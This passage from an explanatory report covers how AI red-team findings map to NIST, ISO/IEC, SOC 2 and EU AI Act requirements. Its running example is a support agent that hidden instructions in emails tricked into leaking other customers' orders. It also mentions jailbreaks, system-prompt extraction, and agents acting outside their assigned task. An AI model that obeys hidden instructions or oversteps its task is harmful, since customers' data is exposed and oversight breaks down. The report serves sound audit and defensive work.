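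Red-team results can't provide evidence for some other subcategories. MEASURE 3.3 covers processes through which users and affected communities report problems and appeal against a system's outcomes. NIST's reasoning, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-3.3*, is that the people who build and run a system often can't see its effects and may need to hear directly from those affected. An auditor would look for the complaint form, the log of complaints and what staff did about them, and attacking the model would reveal nothing about these. Red-team results also don't help with the inventory of AI systems (GOVERN 1.6), staff training (GOVERN 2.2) or environmental impact (MEASURE 2.12).

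MANAGE 2.4 covers the means to switch off a system that misbehaves and the assignment of responsibility for doing so. A red team can provoke the misbehaviour and time the staff's response, but only if the client has agreed to an exercise that tests its people as well as its model.

### The Generative AI Profile

The companion for generative AI, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), came out in July 2024, and most people call it the Generative AI Profile or NIST AI 600-1. A profile applies the framework's functions to a particular setting or technology. This one defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

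- CBRN information or capabilities (help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons)
- Confabulation (false content that the system presents with confidence)
- Dangerous, violent, or hateful content
- Data privacy
- Environmental impacts
- Harmful bias or homogenization
- Human-AI configuration (for example, users who rely on a system too much or grow attached to it)
- Information integrity (for example, large-scale disinformation)
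- Information security
- Intellectual property
- Obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content
- Value chain and component integration (parts from suppliers that nobody can trace or has properly vetted)

These categories describe harmful content, unlike the tags on the Llama findings. In the Profile, self-harm instructions belong under dangerous content, a gendered job advertisement under harmful bias, a script for misleading voters under information integrity, and malicious code and phishing emails under information security. A compliance officer could use these labels to send each finding to the right colleague. The list reflects the evidence available in mid-2024, and NIST left out speculative risks about more advanced systems. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, sees a widening gap between the NIST framework and AI agents, and mentions a community proposal for a separate agentic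 profile.

The Profile suggests more than 200 actions for addressing the twelve risks. Each has an identifier, a description and a list of the risks it addresses, according to the AI Alliance, an industry and research group. Action MS-2.6-007, listed on myctrl.tools, is to regularly evaluate how vulnerable a system is to circumvention of its safety measures. This closely describes jailbreak testing. NIST files the action under safety (MEASURE 2.6), whereas Dreadnode tags the Llama jailbreaks under security (MEASURE 2.7). Either choice is defensible, but a company that files jailbreaks under MEASURE 2.6 also has to state its risk tolerance and show that the system stays within it.

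Some actions apply long before there is a product. GV-1.3-003, as reproduced in the Secure Controls Framework, calls for a test plan and response policy before developing highly capable models, with periodic checks for misuse of weapons information and offensive cyber capabilities. A red-team report on a finished model can be one result of such a plan, but it can't show that the plan existed before development began.

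MEASURE 1.3 in the core framework calls for testing by internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, by independent assessors, or by both. The Playbook also suggests using separate testing teams and checking whether they have enough independence and resources. The Profile's appendix on red teaming describes four kinds of team: members of the public, specialists in the relevant field, a mix of the two, and people working with generative AI. NIST links the quality of the results to the team's background and expertise. It also recommends further analysis before an organisation uses the results in its decisions, and a raw export from a testing tool does not include that analysis.

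### Revision and newer security guidance

NIST is revising the AI RMF and will update the Playbook afterwards. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) notes that the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. GOVERN 3, on workforce diversity and inclusion, will presumably change, and the environmental subcategory may too. It is harder to guess what will happen to MEASURE 2.11, on fairness and bias. Respan advises recording the edition beside every OWASP label, and that advice will therefore apply to NIST tags too.

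Newer NIST documents deal with security more directly. In April 2026 the agency published a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure. It has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596), which applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. In a summary of the preliminary draft, KPMG says regulators may use the profile as a benchmark for diligence even though it is voluntary.

Control overlays for SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, could matter more to auditors. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. US federal agencies generally choose controls from the catalogue when they follow the NIST Risk Management Framework, according to MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report*. That framework is a process for information systems and is unrelated to the AI RMF despite the similar name. According to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an unsigned reference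 page, overlays for generative and agentic AI were expected in the second half of 2026, with no fixed date. With a finished overlay, a tester could map the support agent's leak to the specific control that failed, such as a limit on database access.

In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems and their mitigations, with comments open until 18 December. The draft refers to "SI" throughout because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains. The taxonomy indexes agentic attacks so that they can be referenced precisely, and testers may eventually cite it the way they cite ATLAS. NIST also plans voluntary principles for incidents in which highly capable agents act outside their assigned task during training or evaluation, which can happen in a red-team exercise.

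### Promptfoo's preset for Measure

Promptfoo is a tool for evaluating and red-teaming applications built on language models. According to its code repository, it is now part of OpenAI and remains open source, so a company that tests an OpenAI model with it is using the model vendor's own tool. Anyone can read the code, but according to Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins*, many of the tests get their attacks from Promptfoo's servers, so part of the work happens on the vendor's side.

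The tool has 157 plugins, each of which generates malicious inputs for one kind of weakness. A preset is a shorthand that runs a chosen set of them. Promptfoo's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* describes a preset for the Measure function, with a shorthand for individual measures. Three of them show how well the tests fit:

| Measure | Tests in the preset | What the tests look for |
|---|---|---|
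| 2.7, security and resilience | Cybercrime, shell injection, SQL injection | Content related to cybercrime; system commands run through the model; manipulated database queries |
| 2.11, fairness and bias | Harassment and bullying, hate speech, insults | Abusive text |
| 3.3, feedback from users | Excessive agency, misinformation | A model that takes too much initiative; false or misleading claims |

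A documented run of the Promptfoo preset is limited evidence for MEASURE 2.7. The cybercrime test checks whether the model will help criminals, which has little to do with whether the system is secure. Promptfoo lists the injection tests as not applicable to simple prompt-and-response designs, so a chatbot with no tools could pass them because there was nothing to attack. The preset also leaves out indirect prompt injection and poisoning of the documents a system retrieves, although Promptfoo has plugins for both. None of the preset's three tests covers resilience as NIST defines it.

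The three tests for MEASURE 2.11 don't check for unequal treatment. A polite agent could pass all three while approving fewer refunds for customers with foreign-sounding names. To detect this, testers would have to send requests that differ only in the customer's apparent group and compare the outcomes. Promptfoo's separate plugins for age, disability, gender and race bias are much closer to the measure, but this preset doesn't include them.

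A pass would be no evidence for MEASURE 3.3, because neither test involves a complaint process. Promptfoo acknowledges that 3.3 needs organisational procedures, and that environmental impact (2.12) and the business context of 4.3 also need work outside the tool. But the preset assigns attacks to 3.3 and 4.3, and Promptfoo offers "complete NIST AI RMF compliance testing across all measures" on the same page.

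The preset also reuses tests heavily. The excessive-agency plugin appears under 13 of the 20 measures that have any tests, and it is the only test for four of them. Passing or failing that one plugin would therefore improve or worsen a system's results on more than half of these 20 measures.

Some of the labels are wrong as well. Promptfoo describes MEASURE 2.8 as covering privacy and data protection, and assigns access-control tests to it, but NIST's 2.8 covers transparency and accountability. Promptfoo describes MEASURE 2.4 as covering regular safety evaluation, which is NIST's 2.6, while NIST's 2.4 covers monitoring a system in production. Promptfoo's list also omits MEASURE 1.3, which covers independent assessors. An auditor who receives a report from the preset should check its labels against NIST's text before reading any result.

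Another tool, described in *AI Compliance & Risk Frameworks*, goes further and marks each measure PASS or FAIL based on its test results. Its sample report fails a system on MEASURE 2.1, which covers documenting test sets, metrics and tools, even though the report itself would be some of that documentation.

### Defences in state law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 (SB 24-205) gave the voluntary AI RMF legal force by recognising it, along with ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for an affirmative defence, as Dhiman recounts. Under the Act as passed, a company could escape liability for a violation by proving that it had discovered and cured the violation, for example through adversarial testing or red teaming, and that it otherwise complied with a recognised framework such as NIST's.

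A red-team report with a retest would have done much to prove the first part. The second part, compliance with NIST's framework, would have been harder to prove because NIST says the framework is not a checklist, users can choose among its subcategories, and nobody can be certified against it. Findings with MEASURE tags would have covered at most one of the framework's four functions. The company would also have needed its risk tolerances, its record of who was responsible for what, and its decisions on the risks that testing found.

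Colorado repealed and replaced the Act in 2026. The National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act Released* (2026) reports that on 6 October the state published new draft rules for the replacement, which covers automated decision-making technology, and that a public hearing is due on 26 October. The changes it describes concern when a tool "materially" influences a decision and what rights consumers have after an adverse outcome. Companies that started mapping their tests to NIST to use the old defence no longer have that reason to do so.

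Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through testing, including adversarial or red-team testing. A separate defence covers companies that discover the violation through internal review and substantially comply with NIST's Generative AI Profile or a comparable framework. A Texas defendant could therefore rely on a red-team report with no framework tags, provided the record shows that the company found the problem through the test. The Act's prohibitions are fairly narrow, and most concern systems developed or deployed with the intent to cause particular harms, so an accidental leak like the support agent's would probably fall under other laws.

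Dhiman observes that, outside these statutes, US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the framework as an expected baseline, even though the president rescinded the 2023 executive order that had promoted it.

### When the record helps the other side

Red-team records that support a company's legal defence can also be used against it. TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law* (2026) summarises advice on this problem from a panel of lawyers and security specialists at the 2026 RSAC security conference. Kip Boyle, a security consultant, warned that the other side in a lawsuit may be able to obtain the records. In his view, the worst case is a finding that the company knew about and chose not to fix, which could become a "smoking gun".

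Some companies try to protect their reports with attorney-client privilege, the US rule that lets clients withhold confidential legal advice from the opposing side. Boyle said copying lawyers on emails is not enough. David Patariu, an attorney on the panel, said that if a company claims privilege after an engineering team has run the tests, the claim won't hold up in court and will look like an attempt to hide the documents. He advised companies to get legal advice before testing starts.

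Companies map red-team findings to frameworks so that customers, auditors and regulators can use them, but showing a legally privileged report to outsiders can forfeit the privilege. A company probably can't both share a report and keep it privileged, so it needs to decide in advance which records to share.

The panel still favoured documented testing. Patariu expects regulators and company boards to ask for the results and then what the company did about them, and he thinks a company that can't prove it tested will look negligent. The panelists gave professional opinions and cited no court decisions, and some of them earn their living from testing or advising on it. For unfixed findings, MANAGE 1.3 of the AI RMF lists accepting a risk as a possible response, alongside mitigating, transferring and avoiding it, and MANAGE 1.4 covers documenting the risks that remain. A dated decision to accept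 a finding, with reasons and the name of whoever made it, is easier to defend than a ticket that stayed open for a year, but it also proves that the company knew about the finding.

### The support agent under the AI RMF

An auditor working with the AI RMF could use the record of the shop's agent, with its 12 leaks in 200 attempts before the email filter and none in 200 after it, as follows:

| Subcategory | What the record supports | What the auditor still needs |
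|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.7 | The shop tested one route of attack and documented the result | Tests of other routes, and of how the agent behaves when something breaks |
| MEASURE 2.10 | The shop examined one way that personal data can leak | The other ways, such as a customer simply asking for someone else's order |
| MEASURE 2.6 | The rate before and after the fix | A tolerance that the shop set beforehand |
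| MAP 5.1 | How often the attack works when someone tries it | How often someone will try it, and what a leak costs the customer |
| MANAGE 1.3 | The shop responded with a filter and checked it | Why it chose a filter over tighter database permissions |
| MANAGE 1.4 | Nothing | A statement of the remaining risk |
| MEASURE 3.3 | Nothing | A way for customers to report a leak, and proof that somebody reads the reports |

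Promptfoo's preset might have found the leak, since its privacy tests try to extract personal data from connected databases. Any such find would have been luck, because the preset has no test for instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

The missing entry for MANAGE 1.4 is the most serious gap. The agent can still read every customer's orders, and only the filter prevents a cleverly worded email from exposing them. If a new phrasing gets past the filter next year, a customer's lawyer could use the red-team report to show that the shop knew what the agent could disclose. The shop's best reply would be a dated document explaining why it left the permission in place, or a record that it has since removed the permission.

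## ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2: auditing an organisation's management and controls

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems. An organisation can get a certificate for it, unlike for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. ISO/IEC 27001 is the older equivalent for information security. SOC 2 is a type of report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service provider's controls. In all three, the auditor examines how an organisation works, and a red-team report is evidence alongside training records, meeting minutes and access logs.

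### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

A management system consists of the policies, objectives and processes with which an organisation runs some part of its work. As the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* points out, ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar structure to ISO/IEC 27001, with numbered clauses followed by a list of controls in Annex A. India adopted the text unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) contains the central sequence:

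1. The organisation sets criteria that separate acceptable AI risks from unacceptable ones.
2. It assesses its risks, including the consequences for individuals and societies and, where applicable, the realistic likelihood of each risk.
3. It decides how to treat the risks and which controls this takes, and compares its choice with Annex A to make sure it has left out nothing necessary.
4. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion.
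5. Management approves the treatment plan and accepts the risks that remain.

The organisation then has to run the controls, monitor whether they work, audit itself, report the results to top management and correct what went wrong. A certificate means an outside auditor examined this system and found that it meets the standard.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not report how a model behaved. The standard sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed, because each organisation writes its own risk criteria. A shop that tolerates no leaks and a shop whose managers accepted a 6% leak rate in writing could both hold certificates, although an auditor would probably ask the second how its criteria fit data-protection law. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025) requires the certificate to state that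 it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so neither shop can put an ISO/IEC 42001 mark on its support agent.

The organisation also chooses which of its activities the management system covers. The shop could certify how it manages product recommendations and leave out the support agent. A customer who receives the certificate should read the scope first, then ask for the statement of applicability, whose version number appears on the certificate. Snowflake's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 설명*, a Korean-language guide from a data company that holds a certificate, acknowledges that the certificate doesn't answer every technical question. The certificate does reduce doubt about whether formal processes, an audit cycle and executive oversight exist.

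European standards bodies have also adopted the text, as shown by the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026). Adoption alone does not make it a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act.

### Where a red-team report serves as evidence

No clause of ISO/IEC 42001 mentions red teaming. Several clauses and Annex A controls still call for records that a red-team report can supply:

| Clause or control | What a red-team report can support | What an auditor would sample |
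|---|---|---|
| 6.1.2, risk assessment | How often an attack works and what it exposes | Several findings, traced to entries in the list of risks |
| 6.1.3, risk treatment | The reason for adding a control | The treatment plan and the matching line in the statement of applicability |
| 6.1.4 and A.5, impact assessment | A misuse the organisation could foresee, and who it would harm | The assessment for one system, with its date |
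| 7.2, competence | Who did the testing | Evidence of the testers' education, training or experience |
| 8.1, operational control | Whether a control worked on the day of the test | Logs of the same control from other days |
| A.6.2.4, verification and validation | A test against a written requirement | The requirement, the test plan and the decision to release |
| 9.1, monitoring and measurement | A trend across repeated tests | Results from several runs that used the same method |
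| 10.2, corrective action | A failure, its repair and the retest | Selected findings, followed from cause to closure |

Auditors rarely read everything, so they ask for a complete list, choose items from it and follow each one through the records. From a year's findings, an auditor might choose ten and ask for the risk entry, decision, fix and retest for each. They may also start with a filter that is running today and look for the test or risk that led to it. If a red team hands over only its most striking findings, these checks are nearly worthless because the auditor can't tell what is missing.

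Clause 6.1.2 calls for a risk assessment process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated. Red-team figures can fall short of this if the scoring rule changes. In Dreadnode's test of Llama 4 Scout, the success rate was 85% with weak findings counted and 62.5% without them. If the shop used the looser rule in spring and the stricter one in autumn, its measured risk would drop by about a quarter with no change to the agent. An auditor who samples two reports should compare the scoring rules before comparing the rates.

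The impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 has to cover "foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use. Once red-team testers have obtained a stranger's order by hiding an instruction in an email, the shop can hardly argue that this misuse was unforeseeable, and an assessment that still omits it is out of date.

Red teaming fits most clearly under control A.6.2.4, which Cyberday's *AI system verification and validation* lists under that title. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) defines verification as confirming, through objective evidence, that a system fulfils specified requirements. Validation confirms the same for the requirements of a particular intended use. Both need a requirement to confirm, so testers who set out to see what breaks may find many problems without verifying anything. If the shop had first written that the agent must never disclose an order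 to anyone except the buyer, the original 200 attempts would count as a failed verification, and the retest would count as a successful one for that attack.

An organisation can also exclude A.6.2.4 from its management system. A company that only uses an AI product bought from a supplier might argue that verification is the supplier's job and justify the exclusion in its statement of applicability. A tool that tags the company's findings with "A.6.2.4" would then be linking them to a control the company has formally excluded. The auditor has to check tags against the statement of applicability as well as the standard.

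An organisation may also add its own controls or take them from other sources, because Annex A is not exhaustive. The shop could add a control that limits the agent's database account to the sender's own orders. A leak would then map to a named control that either was missing or did not work, which gives more information than any preset tag.

Faults in the testing itself map most naturally to a management standard. Pillar Security's *Limited Foreign Language Red Teaming*, an entry in the vendor's risk catalogue, describes testers who attack a system in one language and miss weaknesses that other languages would expose. Pillar maps this to A.6.2.4 and to A.5.4, which concerns the impact on individuals and groups. The link to A.6.2.4 is sound, since leaving out the languages customers speak is a mistake in how the organisation tests, but the entry doesn't give the explanation that the link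 to A.5.4 needs.

Auditors and engineers are most likely to disagree about corrective action. The standard defines a nonconformity as the non-fulfilment of a requirement, so the 12 leaks aren't automatically one, but they become one if the shop's own rules forbid such disclosure. A corrective action has to eliminate the cause so that the problem doesn't come back. The shop's email filter blocks the testers' route, but an auditor could fairly argue that the cause is the agent's access to every customer's orders.

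### Promptfoo's ISO 42001 preset

Promptfoo, whose preset for NIST's Measure function has several wrong labels, also offers a preset for ISO/IEC 42001. According to Promptfoo's *ISO 42001*, the standard "covers seven key risk domains", and a scan produces a report card on compliance with the standard's requirements.

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10, and Snowflake's guide lists nine topics for the controls in Annex A: AI policy, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of AI systems, and third-party relationships. The standard isn't divided into Promptfoo's seven domains, which look more like Annex C, where the standard gives examples of objectives that an organisation might adopt. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) shows Annex C headings for five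 of the seven: privacy, robustness, safety, security and transparency. Annex C is informative, meaning it contains no requirements.

| Promptfoo's domain | What the tests try | Where the standard deals with the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability and human oversight | Making the model exceed its authority, leave its assigned role or encourage blind trust | Named people with responsibility and authority (5.3, A.3) |
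| Fairness and bias | Eliciting bias by age, disability, gender or race, and hate speech | Consequences for groups (6.1.4, A.5) |
| Privacy | Extracting personal data by asking, by deception, from other sessions or from connected databases | Consequences for individuals (6.1.4, A.5) and data controls (A.7) |
| Robustness | Smuggling instructions in invisible characters and extracting the system prompt | Life-cycle controls (A.6) |
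| Security | Injecting system commands or database queries, forging server requests and reaching debug functions | Life-cycle controls (A.6) |
| Safety | Eliciting help with weapons, violent crime, child exploitation or cybercrime | Foreseeable misuse (6.1.4) |
| Transparency | Eliciting invented facts, impersonation, unverifiable claims, and statements on politics or religion | Information for users and others (A.8) |

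The categories match the standard more closely in name than in content. Accountability in the standard means that top management has assigned responsibilities to people, which attacks on a chatbot can't establish. Transparency is mostly about what an organisation tells users, so a company could pass every test in that row while publishing nothing about its system. The fairness tests improve on Promptfoo's NIST preset, which has none of the four bias tests.

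The most important gap for the shop is in the robustness row. Promptfoo describes this domain as resistance to prompt injection, but neither of the domain's two plugins hides a readable instruction in a document or email that the system processes. The database test under privacy might still find the leak in a different way.

A Promptfoo run across all seven domains attacks an AI system and does not test the management system, so Promptfoo is wrong to call it "a comprehensive assessment of your AI management system's compliance". An organisation could get a perfect score without an AI policy, an internal audit or a statement of applicability, and a certified organisation could get a poor score.

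The feature most useful to an auditor, described further down the same page, is the custom plugin. Users write instructions for generating attacks and a rule for grading the answers, so the shop could turn its own requirement into a test. The grading rule needs care, though. In Promptfoo's example, which concerns a customer's financial history, the answer must withhold the information and explain that privacy regulations forbid sharing it. An agent that refused without giving that reason would fail, and an auditor who saw only the failure would conclude that it had leaked the information.

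### Requirements for certification bodies

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Accreditation bodies can use it to judge whether a certifier is competent. *ISO 42001 Explained*, published by DQS, which sells certification, notes that accreditation arrangements for ISO/IEC 42001 are still developing. A customer should therefore check that a certifier's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001.

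Under ISO/IEC 42006, an auditor must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for at least four years, and with AI for at least one. Each auditor must also have completed 24 hours of audit training and have recently done audits under supervision. The team as a whole must know risk management, bias, machine learning and every control in Annex A. For up to two years after 2025, a team leader who lacks the necessary ISO/IEC 42001 audits can substitute three ISO/IEC 27001 audits.

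The required knowledge doesn't include adversarial testing, so a qualified audit team could have no one who has ever tried a prompt injection. It can check that the shop followed up each finding, but it may not notice that the red team skipped an obvious attack.

Independence rules bar a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not recommend specific solutions, carry out clients' internal audits (even under a name such as "inspection" or "assessment") or outsource the certification work. Since red-team reports usually end with recommended fixes, a company that red-teamed the shop's agent and then certified the shop would very probably break these rules.

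Another rule affects companies that keep red-team reports under attorney-client privilege. Before the audit, the certifier has to ask whether the client is withholding any information as confidential, including records of how well its controls work. If the certifier decides it can't do an adequate audit without that information, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access. A company that wants both privilege and a certificate might give the certifier a separate list of findings with dates, owners and status that leaves out the lawyers' analysis.

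### Red-team reports under ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2

An ISO/IEC 27001 audit follows the same pattern, with a scope, a risk assessment, a statement of applicability and internal audits. It covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Annex A of the 2022 edition has 93 controls, including restrictions on access to information, prevention of data leaks, management of technical vulnerabilities and security testing during development. Companies commonly file penetration tests under the last two, and they can file AI red-team reports there too.

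Only some AI findings belong in that file. The support agent's leak does, as a leak from an ordinary program would, because an outsider obtained confidential data. The gendered job advertisement from Llama 4 Scout doesn't, because it neither exposed nor altered information. If a company files every AI finding under ISO/IEC 27001, its security auditor receives results that are irrelevant to the standard, and the people who should handle discrimination may never see the findings that concern them.

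SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A service provider describes its system and controls, and an independent accounting firm examines them against the institute's Trust Services Criteria. Security is always in scope, and the provider can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The firm issues an opinion, not a certification. The criteria let the provider choose its controls and give penetration testing as one example of how management can evaluate them. AI red teaming can serve the same purpose.

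A red-team report has to contain more than a penetration test report does. SC Media's *AI Red Teamings versus traditional Application Security testing* explains that a penetration test assumes the same input always gives the same output, which isn't true of a language model. Another tester could still repeat the attack on the support agent 200 times and expect roughly 12 successes, so the article goes too far in concluding that standard methods can't produce reproducible exploits against AI. A report can call a patched server "fixed" without further detail, but for an agent it also has to state the number of attempts.

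Penetration testers attack code and infrastructure, while AI red teams attack the boundary between the developer's instructions and everything else the model reads. A clean penetration test of the shop's website therefore gives no assurance about the agent, even though the shop may file both kinds of test under one control. An auditor who sees "annual penetration test: completed" should check whether the agent was in scope.

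It can be hard to tell who is responsible for the model. If the shop rents its model from another company, the SOC 2 report may exclude that company's controls and name it as an outside provider. A jailbreak caused by weak safety training could then fall outside the shop's report, and the model company's own SOC 2 report may not address it either. The AIUC-1 scheme covers controls specific to AI agents and deliberately doesn't repeat those in SOC 2.

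### A single date or a whole period

A SOC 2 report is either Type 1 or Type 2. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed as of one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively throughout a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and any exceptions. Readers of a Type 2 report can therefore see which control failed and how often, while an ISO certificate shows only the audit's outcome.

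Nearly every red-team report covers a few days of testing. That can be enough for a Type 1 opinion on the shop's email filter, but it is only a small part of the evidence needed for a Type 2 report.

When an audit covers a period, the control worth auditing is the shop's practice of testing the agent before each change goes live. Suppose the shop changed the model, the system prompt or the agent's permissions nine times between January and June. The accountant would take the list of changes from the deployment system rather than from the red team, and look for a test dated before each release. If only seven of the nine changes had one, the accountant would report two exceptions, even if the agent had leaked nothing during that time.

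Changes of model deserve particular attention because earlier test results don't carry over to the new model. The 200 failed attempts in the shop's retest were made against one model, with one system prompt and one version of the filter. A new model may follow instructions in an email that the old one ignored, or phrase its replies in a way that an output check doesn't recognise. If a supplier updates a hosted model under the same name, the shop may not know that its evidence is out of date. It can reduce this risk by fixing the model version in its configuration, where the supplier allows that, and recording the version in every test.

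Evidence about controls outside the model lasts longer. If a database permission prevents the agent from reading anyone else's orders, it does so whichever model the agent uses, and a test of that permission stays valid until someone changes it. This is another reason to prefer the permission to the filter.

ISO/IEC's specification on testing AI describes periodically repeating the initial model tests as "essential" for consistent performance in production. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not specify a model, and it normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. The shop's agent could easily use several models in that time, and the certificate would rightly remain valid as long as the shop kept assessing the changes.

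### The missing standard for red teaming

Nothing in ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 explains how to run a red-team test. A joint group of software-testing and AI experts at ISO and IEC is working on this in the ISO/IEC 42119 series:

| Part | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Formal methods, simulation and evaluation | Final draft in 2026 |
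| 7 | Red teaming | Work item, registered in April 2025 |
| 8 | Quality of generative systems that take and produce text | Work item; the working group had prepared a draft by June 2026 |

Part 2 builds on ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, the general series on software testing. Anyone who claims to follow Part 2 has to test according to the processes in 29119-2 and document the tests according to 29119-3. The processes have three levels: organisational, management and dynamic. For the shop, these would be a policy of testing agents before release, a test plan for this agent, and sending the 200 emails and recording the replies. Testers can work without a script, so an expert who improvises can comply if the tests are documented according to 29119-3.

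Testers start the plan by identifying risks and estimating how severe and how likely each one is. They then choose tests for the risks that testing can reduce. This fits ISO/IEC 42001 well, because the shop's risk assessment can supply the list of risks. Part 3, as described in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), supplements testing with analysis by formal methods and simulation.

Part 7 would fill the gap most directly. According to the scope in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, it will define terms, cover risks and attack routes, describe how to plan and carry out a red-team assessment, and set out procedures for reporting findings. It will apply to all types of AI system and follow the 29119 processes "as appropriate". But the project is still at stage 20.00, where ISO registers new projects. In late August 2026, sixteen months after the project began,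 the German standards body DIN still listed it as a work item on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*.

Its scope is also to provide "guidance", whereas Part 2 contains requirements. An auditor could use a guidance document to judge whether a red team's method was sensible, but nobody could be in breach of it.

Part 8 of ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* may be more useful to auditors because it is meant to include requirements as well as guidance. Singapore proposed it, and the ISO/IEC committee for AI discussed it in April 2026. SmartCitiesWorld reports that it is meant to make results more reproducible and comparable by standardising approaches to benchmarking and red teaming. It will build on Part 7, so a delay to Part 7 could also delay Part 8.

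The proposal, which BSI, the British standards body, published for comment as *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, limits red teaming to attacks through prompts. It leaves out data poisoning and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. It also deliberately avoids quantitative details, such as a minimum number of prompts. If the final text does the same, one company could follow the standard with 20 prompts and another with 20,000. Their results would be comparable in form, but a reader would still have to check the number of attempts before comparing them.

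The proposal probably covers the support agent's hidden instruction, because the instruction arrives as text and leads to a text reply. It is less clear whether the proposal would cover the agent's access to the order database. Until the two parts appear, a red team has to name its own method in the report, for example OWASP's manual or the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide, so that an auditor can compare the work with it.

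### The support agent in each audit

Suppose the red team tested the shop's agent in early March, the email filter went live in the middle of that month, and the shop chose January to June as its SOC 2 period. The same record would then serve four purposes:

| Audit | What the record supports | What the auditor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The shop tested an AI system, treated the risk and checked the treatment | The risk entry, the filter in the statement of applicability, an analysis of the cause, and management's acceptance of the remaining risk |
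| ISO/IEC 27001 | The shop found and treated a weakness that exposed customer data | The reason the agent's account can read every order, and who approved it |
| SOC 2 Type 1, as of 30 June | The filter can stop the attack that the testers used | Proof that the same filter was in place on 30 June, in front of the same model |
| SOC 2 Type 2, January to June | The filter worked on one day in March | Filter logs from mid-March to June, and a test for every later change to the agent |

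The Type 2 report is the most difficult for the shop, because the filter did not exist for the first ten weeks of the period. The shop has to describe its controls as they were, including the change in March, and the accountant will check what protected customers' orders before then. If nothing did, the accountant may qualify the opinion on confidentiality.

Both the ISO/IEC 27001 auditor and the accountant are likely to ask whether anyone used the weakness before the testers found it. The red-team report can't show this, so the shop would have to search its stored emails for hidden instructions and its agent's old replies for order details that did not belong to the recipient. It can only do so if it kept those emails and replies.

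## The EU AI Act: adversarial testing as a legal duty

The frameworks covered so far bind an organisation only if it adopts them, signs a contract that refers to them, or wants a legal defence tied to them. The EU AI Act is a law, and Article 55(1)(a) explicitly requires adversarial testing. The article applies only to developers of the most capable AI models, though people often cite it as if it covered every company that red-teams a chatbot. A firm that builds a chatbot on someone else's model has other duties, most of which don't mention adversarial testing.

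### Who has to test under Article 55

Prighter's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the article, which requires providers to evaluate such models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

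A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, a measure of computation) to train, according to *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a Commission press release republished by PubAffairs Bruxelles.

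Systemic risk narrows the group much further. The definition, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products built on those models. The Act presumes such a risk when a model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a hundred times the other threshold. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have the duty. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they also warned that hundreds of models could cross the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise the threshold or add other criteria.

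The article's wording also leaves out much of what red teams do. The duty concerns the model, so it does not cover a test of one company's application, with its own filters and database. It also concerns systemic risks. Of Dreadnode's findings for Llama 4 Scout, the script for misleading voters and the malicious code are at least related to risks the EU has in mind. The gendered job advertisement is a real fault, but much weaker models can produce one too, so it is hard to call it a risk specific to high-impact capabilities.

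The duty began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026.

### "Standardised protocols" without a standard

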